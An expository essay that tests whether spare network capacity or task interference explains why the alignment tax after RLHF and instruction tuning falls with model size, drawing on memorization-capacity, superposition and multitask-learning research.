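# Spare capacity and task interference as explanations for an alignment tax that depends on model size

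## The pattern to be explained and the hypothesis

An alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developers train it to follow instructions, match human preferences or behave safely. In some experiments the tax depends on the size of the model. After the training, small models do worse on tests they could handle before, while large models of the same design do as well or better. One possible explanation is a difference in capacity, which is how much a network of a given size can store or represent. On this account, a large network has spare capacity that its first training left unused, so it can learn a new objective without losing anything. A small network has no spare capacity, so it has to lose some of what it learned before.

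### Training, testing and the tax

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. The smallest models have millions of parameters and large ones have many billions; a "13B" model has 13 billion. In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Each adjustment uses the gradient, a list of how fast the prediction error changes with each parameter. Training moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

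Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. An alignment tax can arise because fine-tuning updates the same parameters that pretraining set, and the gradient of the new task carries no information about which of them an old skill depends on.

The best-known kind of alignment training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version in three steps. First, contractors write examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on them. Contractors then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

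Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

total reward = preference score − λ × D_KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and λ sets the price of moving. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, set λ to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed under 100. The penalty therefore typically came to less than 0.1. On their scale, a difference of 0.1 between two answers moves the predicted chance that a person prefers the better one from 50 percent to about 52.5 percent. They remark themselves that the term might be unnecessary. Whatever kept the skills of their large models intact, it was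 hardly the penalty.

Researchers mainly test a model's skills with zero-shot prompts, which contain only the question or instruction, or few-shot prompts, which also contain a handful of worked examples. The examples show the model what sort of answer the test requires, so a gain that appears only without them may not be a gain in skill.

With that in place, the tax has a simple definition:

alignment tax = score before alignment training − score after it

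If a model's score on a test falls from 60 to 55 after alignment training, the alignment tax is 5 points. If the score rises to 63 instead, the tax is −3, which Bai and colleagues call an "alignment bonus". The tax is always specific to a test. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for drops on two reading-comprehension sets, a sentence-completion set and French-to-English translation, and they greatly reduced those drops by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses benchmarks for general knowledge, instruction following, science questions, Python programming and school mathematics. The average tax across such benchmarks can be zero even when one skill has improved and another has declined.

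### The two results behind the idea

The result most people have in mind comes from Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 ran RLHF on models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers provided the feedback by picking the more helpful of two responses in some conversations and the more harmful of two in others. The researchers plotted mean accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after RLHF. The small models lost accuracy, and the paper calls these losses severe taxes. The 13B and 52B models scored higher than their untuned versions zero-shot and about the same few-shot.

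The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, so there may have been a slight alignment tax even at 52B.

The same study has a second version of the pattern that bears more directly on the question of room. The researchers took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the ordinary conversational RLHF, whose data contained almost no code. Small models got worse at writing Python functions and large ones got better. Here the training touched one thing and the damage in small models turned up in another. (The 3B model is missing from this comparison because the researchers could not get its training to run stably.)

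Bai and colleagues give two reasons to interpret the comparison cautiously. Almost all of their feedback data came from conversations with 52B models, so the small models were learning from judgments about text quite unlike their own. The multiple-choice format they used also tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Either could bias the comparison against small models even if capacity played no role. A year earlier, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had reported a similar disadvantage for small models from a long prompt alone, with no change to the parameters.

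The other founding result is slightly older and does not involve human preferences. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced a method they called instruction tuning. They collected 62 existing datasets, sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task, and rewrote the examples as plain-language instructions. They then fine-tuned a Google model on some clusters and tested it on others left out of the tuning. To study the effect of model size, they held out three clusters (inference between sentences, factual questions answered from memory, and commonsense reasoning) and tuned models with 422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters on about 40 tasks from the rest. Tuning substantially improved performance on the held-out tasks at 68B and 137B but worsened it at 8B and below.

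The crossover near 8B may not be a property of models of that size. A later Google study in the same line used up to 1,836 tasks, and The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* quotes its conclusion that the method is compatible with a range of model sizes. If about 40 tasks were enough to use up the capacity of an 8B network, training on many more should fail for small models.

Both founding results are old and come from models that nobody would choose today, but newer results have not replaced them. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), an October preprint that collects what researchers know about safety and scale, still relies mainly on Anthropic's experiments from 2021 and 2022 for its entry on the tax and model size. It also lists a tax from that period, on the word-prediction test Lambada, that did not vary with size.

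### A newer result on a different quantity

Some recent evidence compares sizes within one model family, which matters because models from different families differ in their data and training as well as their size. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) fed short stories from *The New Yorker* and from a writing-workshop collection to 28 models sentence by sentence. At each point the model generated its own next sentence. Sui then measured how improbable the author's real sentence was under the model, and divided that by how improbable the model's own sentence was. A ratio of 2 means that human prose is twice as improbable under the model as the model's own prose.

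Sui did this for base models (pretrained only) and for the "instruct" versions their developers made from them. The table gives the median ratios for the *New Yorker* stories in the three families that come in several sizes. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Family and size | Base | Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 0.29 |
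| OLMo-2 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.10 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 1.69 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 1.14 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 1.27 |

The ratio barely changes with size in the base models, but post-training raises it less in larger models. In OLMo-2, post-training raises the ratio by 38 percent at 7B and by 8 percent at 32B. The workshop stories show the same pattern.

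This pattern fits the hypothesis, strikingly in OLMo-2 but less so in the other two families. OLMo-3 has only two sizes. In Gemma-3 the difference falls and then rises again, and 0.12 of the overall drop of 0.42 comes from an increase in the base model's ratio. Sui therefore claims only that the difference decreases from the smallest size to the largest. Another of the study's measures is how strongly a sentence depends on the story so far at points where the story could continue in many ways. In OLMo-3 this measure runs against the pattern, because post-training has a larger effect at 32B than at 7B.

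The bigger limitation is that the difference Sui calls an alignment tax is a statistic of text, not a test score. A model whose sentences have become more predictable may do arithmetic exactly as well as before. So the study supports the claim that post-training disturbs a large model's output less than a small one's, but it doesn't show whether the small model has lost a skill.

It is also unclear what "post-training" covers. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a forecasting study that compares base and instruct versions of Meta's models, warns that this comparison bundles RLHF with instruction tuning, safety filtering and format optimization. Sui's comparison has the same problem because it also uses finished releases.

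Across model families, size is a poor predictor of the alignment tax. In Sui's data, the instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B is about as close to human prose as its base model, while Gemma-3-27B, more than three times as large, shows one of the widest gaps. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, uses the term for another quantity, the share of questions on which ten sampled answers all mean the same thing. That share is 28.5 percent for a 14B Qwen3 model, 5.5 percent for a 3B Llama and 1.0 percent for a 7B Mistral, so the largest of the three has the worst result. The share also varies with the training recipe. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation of forgetting after post-training, finds effects that differ between models even within a family. The spare-capacity hypothesis is compatible with these results if it is read as a claim about models that share a design and a training recipe but differ in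 size.

### Where the explanation comes from

Wei and colleagues suggest that for small models, learning the 40 or so tuning tasks "fills the entire model capacity", which makes the model worse at new tasks. In a larger model, they suggest, tuning uses up some capacity but also teaches the model to follow instructions, which it can then do on new tasks with its remaining capacity. They call this "one potential explanation" and run no experiment to check it. *Introducing FLAN*, a Google Research blog post about the same work, says that models that are too small "might" lack the parameters to perform a large number of tasks.

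Bai and colleagues suggest a similar explanation on different grounds. In their discussion of related work, they cite earlier findings that larger models fine-tune more effectively and are much less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old performance after training on something new. They write that they "expect this effect helps to explain" the good scores of their large models, but again they do not test it.

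The two conjectures differ, though they are often conflated. Wei and colleagues propose a mechanism in which the network runs out of capacity. Bai and colleagues appeal to a regularity, that larger models forget less, but leave open why. Forgetting could decrease with size for reasons unrelated to spare capacity, so evidence for the second conjecture is only indirect evidence for the first.

### The hypothesis in four premises

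Spelled out, the spare-capacity hypothesis needs four things to be true.

1. Capacity is finite, and pretraining uses a larger share of it in a small model than in a large one.
2. The alignment objective needs capacity of its own.
3. Without spare capacity, learning the objective displaces pretrained skills: the parameters that carried them come to carry something else.
4. With spare capacity, training leaves those skills in place.

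Let C be a network's capacity, U the part that pretraining uses, and A the amount that the alignment objective requires. The hypothesis is that the network keeps its skills as long as A is no larger than C − U, and that the alignment tax begins when A exceeds this spare capacity.

This inequality depends on the amount of free capacity, whereas premise 1 is about the share. Suppose pretraining filled 99 percent of both a 1B model and a 50B model, and suppose capacity grows in proportion to parameters. The free 1 percent of the large model would be fifty times the size of the small model's, so an objective could fit into the large model but not the small one. The hypothesis might therefore be true even if premise 1 is false as worded. It would be false if pretraining left no room in large models either, or left plenty in small ones.

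Premise 2 looks like the safest of the four, since a model must store what it learns somewhere. But the hypothesis also depends on the size of A. If making a model polite and obedient takes only a tiny adjustment, even a small network should have room for it, and the tax would need another explanation. Wei and colleagues were considering about 40 different tasks, and a preference for helpful and harmless answers may take up much less capacity.

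Premise 3 is a specific claim about how a skill goes missing. A lower score after alignment training is equally compatible with displacement, where the skill is gone from the weights, and suppression, where the skill is still there but the model no longer uses it under the tested prompt. The before-and-after scores above therefore cannot distinguish the two.

The remaining premise, premise 4, is less obvious than it looks, because gradient descent has no rule that steers new learning into unused parts of a network. It changes whichever parameters reduce the new error fastest, and an old skill may well depend on those parameters even when there is plenty of free space elsewhere. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why new learning would go into spare capacity when a network has it.

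Even if all four premises are true, spare capacity does not explain the zero-shot gains at 13B and 52B. It can reduce the tax to zero, which is roughly what Bai and colleagues found for their large models in few-shot tests, but it cannot make the tax negative, and a gain is a negative tax. Wei and colleagues account for such gains with the second half of their conjecture, that tuning also teaches large models to follow instructions, but that half is not a claim about capacity.

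## What it means for a network to run out of capacity

The inequality behind the hypothesis, A ≤ C − U, treats capacity as one number, but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean the number of bits a network's parameters store, the number of features a network of a given width can keep distinct, or the range of functions gradient descent will actually find in training. A network may be short of one and have plenty of the others, so a shortage of one is poor evidence for a shortage of another.

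### Capacity in bits

To count the bits a network stores, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly, which rules out ordinary text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore used biographies of fictional people. A program drew each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random and put them into varied English sentences. Excluding the name, each person's details contain about 47.6 bits. The researchers then trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on up to 10 million of these people, until each fact had appeared in training about 1,000 times.

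To find out how much a network had stored, they measured its prediction error on the words that carry the facts and ignored the rest. Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. A network that gives the right one a probability of 1/200 has learned nothing about it, while a network that is certain of it has learned log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. In general,

bits stored about a fact = log₂(number of possible values) − remaining error in bits

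Dividing the sum over all facts by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter. The best networks reached 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The facts about ten million people, including their names, amount to about 516 million bits, so a network that stores 2 bits per parameter needs about 258 million parameters to learn them all. The networks' depth and width made little difference. The networks could also use the facts they stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could largely answer questions about the other half.

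*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of networks by training them on random strings instead of language. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a string 704. Because the data had no pattern, a network could predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. Networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorized small sets of strings completely. As the sets grew, the total memorized stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

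The gap between 2 and 3.6 is not alarming, because the tasks are very different and the biographies also required a network to learn some English. Both experiments support the assumption that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. But the largest network in either experiment had about half a billion parameters, so applying these figures to a 52B model means extrapolating by a factor of about a hundred.

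U, the part of C that pretraining uses, is much harder to estimate than C itself. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which suggests that large models have room to spare. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes over the data. There is enough text to fill any network. For example, Meta trained an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens. At roughly one bit of unpredictable content per token, that is about 500 times what the model can store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

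A full network still learns. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, the networks memorized passages until they reached capacity, then began to replace them with general patterns. This complicates premise 3, because a full network learning something new might lose memorized details, which no benchmark tests, before it loses a skill.

No one has measured U directly, so the matter remains unsettled. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) attributes some forgetting to a lack of remaining capacity, but acknowledges that it uses model size and pretraining loss as proxies and does not measure stored information.

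### How much storage alignment training could need

Premise 2 is that the alignment objective needs capacity of its own, and we can estimate how much in bits. A 1B-parameter model that stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter has room for 2 to 4 billion bits. A preference label records which of two answers a person liked better, so it carries at most one bit, and less if the choice was predictable. A hundred thousand labels therefore carry at most 100,000 bits, or 0.005 percent of the model's storage.

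The labels would also fit easily in the smallest model that Bai and colleagues trained, which had 13 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 26 million bits, and the labels would take up 0.4 percent of that. Even if pretraining had filled 99 percent of the network's capacity, the remaining 260,000 bits would be more than enough for the labels.

One might object that RLHF does not simply store labels, since the model also gets a score for each of the many answers it writes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025), an article from an AI company, gives a bound on what these scores can convey. It applies to policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, in which each update has the form

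update = (direction that makes this answer more likely) × (score relative to the average)

The direction of the update depends only on the model and the answer it wrote, so any information about what the trainers reward must come from the score. A score with B distinguishable levels provides at most log₂ B bits per answer, which is one bit for a right-or-wrong reward and four bits for sixteen levels. Schulman's example is a run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training. At one bit each, those would take up less than 0.3 percent of the storage of a 1B model.

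In RLHF the scores come from a reward model, so extra attempts cannot teach the network more about the raters' choices than the labels contained, though they can pass on other things the reward model learned in pretraining. The bound is also specific to policy gradients, as Schulman points out, and other algorithms could learn more from each attempt. Still, findings on update size are consistent with a low count. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training just 13 parameters brought a 7B model to 91 percent on school mathematics.

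The storage reading of premise 2 therefore looks weak for preference labels. Small models may well lose skills in RLHF, but it is hard to believe that this happens because they lack the capacity to store the labels.

The hypothesis is more plausible for written demonstrations, because the model learns from every token. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text contains around one bit of information per token. A hundred thousand demonstrations of 500 tokens each would therefore contain 50 million bits, five hundred times as much as the labels. That is only 2.5 percent of the 2 billion bits a 1B model can hold, but nearly twice what a 13M model can hold.

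Schulman also reports what this kind of shortage looks like. He froze existing models and trained only a small set of added parameters, called a LoRA adapter, whose size he varied. On instruction and reasoning text, the smaller adapters kept pace with the larger ones at first and then fell behind, and the smaller the adapter, the sooner it did. Their error kept falling, but more slowly. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even the smallest adapter kept up to the end.

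One bit per token is an upper bound, though, because it measures what a model needs to reproduce the demonstrations word for word. Learning to answer in the same manner should take much less, but how much less is an open question. The instruction tuning of Wei and colleagues used demonstrations, so the storage explanation fits their experiment better than it fits RLHF. But it is still hard to reconcile with their result at 8B, where tuning did harm. At 2 bits per parameter, filling even a tenth of that network's storage would take about 1.6 billion tokens of answers, or 40 million for each of the 40 or so tasks, and the network would have to memorize them all.

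A different reply is that a small amount of information can do a lot of damage. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that its author labels speculative, argues that reinforcement learning provides few bits but nearly all of them concern the rewarded task, which is why behavior can change dramatically within a few steps. A small change to the parameters can greatly change what the model does. This seems right, and it fits the formula above. The score limits what an update conveys about the reward, but the direction has as many components as the network has parameters, and the bound does not limit how much the update disturbs them. However, this reply weakens the spare-capacity hypothesis it is meant to defend, because small models need not have been full if the damage comes from disturbance.

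### Capacity as room for features

The more promising defense is that a network can have storage left and still be crowded. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, whose length is the network's width. On a common view, the network encodes each property of the text, or feature, as a direction in the space of these vectors. The language the text is in is one example. A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other, so a network of width m could have at most m features if it kept them completely separate.

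In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks on artificial data and found that the networks represented more features than they had dimensions when the features were sparse, meaning that each was absent most of the time. This is called superposition, and it causes interference between features because directions that are not at right angles overlap.

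For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, a reading of either of the others gives −0.5 when it should give 0. The network can remove this error with a component that turns negative numbers into zero. If two features are present together, however, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and the component does not correct this. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as features rarely occur together.

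Feature directions overlap less in a wider network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, gives the average squared overlap between two directions as 1/m, where m is the network's width, if the directions are spread evenly. If 20 other features are active and their errors are independent, the typical error in reading a feature is √(20/m), or about 14 percent of the feature's strength at a width of 1,000 and 7 percent at 4,000.

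*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which have to represent more than fifty thousand different tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. On this account, small models predict text less well partly because of crowding. In a toy model with strong superposition, the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) falls as 1/m, where m is the network's width. For real language models with public weights, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width would remove about 47 percent of this part of the loss rather than half. The measurements behind this interpretation concern the network's last step, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. According to the review, they do not establish what drives the loss elsewhere.

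If this picture is right, premise 2 can hold despite the storage calculation. A feature such as "this request is harmful" might take very few bits to specify, but in a narrow network its direction will overlap noticeably with those of features that existing skills depend on. Superposition also changes the hypothesis. Under the inequality A ≤ C − U, learning does not harm existing skills as long as there is enough spare capacity. With superposition, every added feature causes some interference at any width, though less in wider networks. So the feature reading predicts an alignment tax that fades gradually with size, while the storage reading predicts one that disappears above a certain size.

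The defense also holds only if alignment training adds features, or at least makes existing ones active at the same time more often. A model trained on much of the web presumably already represents politeness and harm to some extent, so alignment training may only have to change how the model uses those representations.

Researchers also cannot yet say how many features a network of a given width can represent. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024), a theoretical note, argues that superposition cannot be a complete theory of how networks represent features if equally good models trained on the same data learn identical features. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that the toy experiments of 2022 covered only networks with an unlimited supply of fresh data. Alignment training, by contrast, typically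 uses a small, fixed dataset.

### Capacity as what training can find

Both notions concern what a network could hold with the best possible parameters, which gradient descent may not find. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most information that a given training procedure can put into the network, whatever the dataset. They describe their 3.6 bits as a lower bound for this reason.

How much a network of a given size can store depends heavily on how it is trained. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. The researchers then kept the 100 repetitions and added seven times as much junk text, about people who rarely appeared again. The networks now stored as little as a twentieth as much about the people in the useful text. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage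 shrank that reduction from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

A network can therefore lose an old skill while learning a new one even though some setting of its parameters would support both. Marek and colleagues trained a network with 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1000. With ordinary training, learning each new task wiped out the earlier ones. When they repeated the sequence with replay, mixing in examples of the old tasks that the network itself had generated, it kept all four. The network had enough bits and width for all four tasks, so the forgetting in the first run happened because nothing in the training preserved the old answers, not because the network was full.

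An alignment tax in a small model could have the same cause. If a larger network only makes it easier for gradient descent to find parameters that preserve old skills, the tax will shrink with size even though no network in the comparison had run out of capacity. However, Marek and colleagues think that capacity does become the limit in small models trained on very large amounts of text.

### Pruning and low precision as gauges of unused capacity

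Nobody can measure U directly in a finished model, but one could try to estimate it by compressing the model. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, and pruning deletes parameters. The estimate relies on the assumption that if a model performs as well as before, it was not using what was removed.

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks are a good check on this reasoning because the researchers knew how full the networks were. Cutting each parameter from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect, even in networks that had reached the maximum of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, so a model doesn't need spare capacity to tolerate 8-bit storage. Cutting to 4 bits reduced the stored knowledge to 0.7 bits per parameter. But 4 bits can in principle hold 2 bits of knowledge, so the loss probably reflects the compression method, which rounded the parameters after training. Morris and colleagues similarly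 found that doubling parameter size from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity by only 9 percent.

Very low precision is more informative, because a parameter stored in b bits cannot hold more than b bits of information. Morris and colleagues mention work in which language models keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Whatever those models can still do must fit into that space, which is well below the 3.6 bits per parameter that training can fill. This is decent evidence of unused storage, but the models do lose some usefulness, and a compressed model may have lost thousands of rare facts without any visible change on a benchmark.

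Pruning is harder to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li mention in passing that they removed the last layer from networks that were near capacity. If each layer of a 20-layer network held an equal share of the knowledge, 95 percent would remain. They found that significantly less can remain, so the knowledge must be spread across layers. A network that could still learn a great deal might spread its knowledge in the same way, and pruning would then hurt it too. Pruning can also overstate spare capacity. A network that holds a skill in duplicate will survive the deletion of either copy, yet fine-tuning can alter both at once. Even where pruning correctly identifies idle parameters, the result would support premise 1 but not premise 4, because new learning may still change other parameters instead.

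## Negative transfer: when one task makes another worse

Researchers studied networks that get worse at one task because of another long before anyone measured an alignment tax. In multitask learning, one network learns several tasks at the same time. The tasks usually share most of the parameters, and each has a small output part of its own. The idea goes back to a 1997 article by Rich Caruana, and its appeal is that related tasks can help each other. Crawshaw (2020), in *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, lists the expected benefits as better use of data, less overfitting and faster learning. Sometimes the opposite happens, and a task comes out worse than if the network had learned it alone. This is negative transfer:

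negative transfer on a task = loss after joint training − loss of a comparable network trained on that task alone

Both losses are measured on held-out examples. The value is positive when the other tasks did harm and negative when they helped.

Forgetting differs from negative transfer because the network learns the tasks in sequence. Researchers measure it by comparing the network's loss on the old task before and after it learns the new one. The alignment tax measures forgetting, since it compares a model before and after alignment training. Underfitting is a separate problem, in which the network is too small, or has trained too little, to learn even a single task well. Its loss is high whether it trains on a task alone or with others, so its negative transfer may be zero.

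Whether a network shows negative transfer can depend on which single-task networks count as "comparable" in the definition. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained networks on five vision tasks, such as estimating depth and detecting edges, with 3.9 million images of building interiors. In the smaller of their two designs, the loss of a five-task network was 19 percent worse than that of five single-task networks of the same size, but 0.3 percent better than that of five networks that each used a fifth of the computation. For the alignment tax, the full-size baseline is the closer match, since the whole network was available for pretraining before alignment training began.

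### Conflicting gradients

Joint training usually adds up the losses of all the tasks, so each step follows the sum of their gradients. Take a network with only two parameters and two tasks, A and B. Suppose that A's gradient is currently (4, 2) and B's is (−2, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

cos = (4 × (−2) + 2 × 1) / (√20 × √5) = −6/10 = −0.6

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative. Here the conflict is over the first parameter, which should go down for A and up for B. The sum of the gradients is (2, 3), so a step of size 0.01 against it changes the parameters by (−0.02, −0.03). For small steps, the change in each loss is roughly

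A: 4 × (−0.02) + 2 × (−0.03) = −0.14
B: −2 × (−0.02) + 1 × (−0.03) = +0.01

Task A improves and task B gets slightly worse, whereas a step on B alone would have lowered B's loss by 0.05.

One step that hurts B is not yet negative transfer, because the total loss still falls by 0.13, and once A is nearly learned its gradient will shrink and B's will count for more. Yu and colleagues agree that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because the step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other more, than the gradients predict. The same arithmetic applies to a model with billions of parameters, so conflict alone doesn't explain why size should matter.

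### How much room the shared part needs

*Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (Wu, Zhang and Ré, 2020) examines how large the shared part of the network should be. In the simplest case, k linear regression tasks share a module that turns each input into r numbers, and each task makes its prediction from its own weighted sum of those numbers. If r is at least k, the module can reserve one number for each task, so every task gets exactly the solution it would have found alone, and the tasks neither interfere with nor help each other. If r is smaller than k, the tasks have to share, which can help a task that has little data of its own but can harm one that needs something different from the rest.

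They tested this on six text-classification tasks with an LSTM, an older type of language network, and varied the size of the shared module from 5 to 500. Average accuracy peaked at 85.1 percent with a size of 100. Separate networks averaged 82.6 percent, even though their best sizes added up to 1,205. But sharing lowered accuracy at recognizing question types from 85.7 to 78.7 percent.

*Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) states a similar idea as an inequality. The information that a shared representation provides about each task's answer, summed over the tasks, cannot exceed the representation's capacity plus the redundancy among the answers. Suppose the representation can carry one bit about each input, and two tasks each need a yes-or-no answer. One bit is enough for both tasks if their answers always agree, but if the answers are unrelated, performance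 on at least one task has to suffer. Capacity here means how much information about an input the network passes on while processing it, so the figures for bits stored per parameter don't apply.

The linear result is relevant to the alignment bonus at 13B and 52B, which spare capacity alone cannot explain. Alignment training can raise the score on another test only if both use some of the same parts of the network. If they used separate parts, the model would show neither a tax nor a bonus.

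This argument is weaker for language models than for linear regression. A large network has many parameter settings that fit its training data equally well, and a second task can influence which of them training finds, even when the network has enough capacity for both tasks. Wu and colleagues contrast their setting with theories of networks that have far more capacity than the ones they study.

### What happens in a larger network

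Standley and colleagues trained every pair of their five tasks in two networks, one with about 4 million parameters and one with 16.5 million. The baseline this time was two single-task networks, each with half the joint network's computation. On average, joint training made results 1.15 percent worse in the small network and 13.54 percent better in the large one.

Nearly all of the gain comes from edge detection and keypoint detection, so it is weaker support for the idea that small networks lack room than it sounds. For the other three tasks, the average effect moves only from −0.1 to +0.6 percent. The larger network did improve the overall results of joint training, and the number of pairs that lost on balance fell from five of the ten to two. But it hardly reduced how often one task harmed another. Each of the five tasks had four possible partners, which makes 20 cases of one task affecting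 another, and the effect was harmful in 9 of them in the small network and 8 in the large one.

The effects in the two networks were also almost uncorrelated (r = 0.08), whereas we would expect the tasks that clashed most in the small network to remain among the worst in the large one if extra capacity merely softened the same conflicts. For example, training with object labeling made edge detection 35 percent worse in the small network but 28 percent better in the large one. When the researchers trained the large network on 200,000 images instead of 3.9 million, the average benefit fell from 13.54 to 2.6 percent, even though a network with less to learn should have more spare capacity.

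Widening a network does not always remove negative transfer. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) widened the network for a pair of tasks with strong negative transfer, and the transfer stayed negative. The paper attributes this to differences between the tasks' data. This was a single pair, chosen because the harm was severe, so the result shows only that some negative transfer persists despite extra capacity. According to Wu and colleagues, this can happen because even two tasks with nearly the same solution can harm each other if their inputs vary in different ways.

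### Gradient surgery and its critics

If the harm comes from conflicting gradients, one could try to remove the conflict directly. Yu and colleagues do this with a method they call gradient surgery. Whenever two gradients conflict, it removes from each the component that points against the other:

new gradient of A = g_A − (g_A · g_B / |g_B|²) × g_B

In the example above, A's gradient becomes (1.6, 3.2) and B's becomes (−0.8, 1.6). Their sum is (0.8, 4.8), and a step of size 0.01 now lowers A's loss by 0.128 and B's by 0.032.

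In one test of gradient surgery, simulated robots had to learn ten manipulation tasks. A single network learned fewer than half of the tasks with ordinary joint training, but all ten with gradient surgery. Since gradient surgery adds no capacity, the failure under ordinary training can't have been due to a lack of capacity.

Later work casts doubt on gradient surgery, though not on that inference. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that the method has no clear objective at each step and depends in practice on treating the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared surgery and several similar methods with adding up the losses. Once they gave the plain sum the usual protections against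 overfitting, such as stopping training early, none of the other methods consistently beat it. They suspect that these methods work partly by reducing overfitting.

The two-parameter example shows why fixed loss weights might work as well as surgery. The update after surgery, (0.8, 4.8), is 1.3 times A's original gradient plus 2.2 times B's. With two tasks, surgery therefore amounts to choosing new weights for the losses at every step. Fixed weights of 1 for A and 2 for B would give an update of (0, 4), which also improves both tasks, A by 0.08 and B by 0.04.

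Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, checked this at scale by training networks to translate English into French and Chinese. They varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent. Each share gave a different pair of losses, and the pairs formed a trade-off curve. Gradient surgery and four other special methods all landed on this curve rather than below it. In most runs, the task weights these methods chose hardly changed during training. Making the network deeper, from 120 million to 187 million parameters, lowered the whole curve.

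The translation result doesn't settle whether tasks conflict because of optimization or limited capacity. A larger network improved on the trade-off and more sophisticated algorithms did not, which suggests capacity, but a deeper network would presumably translate better into French even if it learned nothing else. To show that interference had shrunk, one would need to subtract the loss of a French-only network from the multitask network's French loss at each size, as the definition of negative transfer requires.

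In another experiment, Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had only 610,000 examples. The training losses still showed a trade-off, but on test data a single weighting of the two languages was best for both. The weighting affected test results mainly by controlling overfitting on Romanian.

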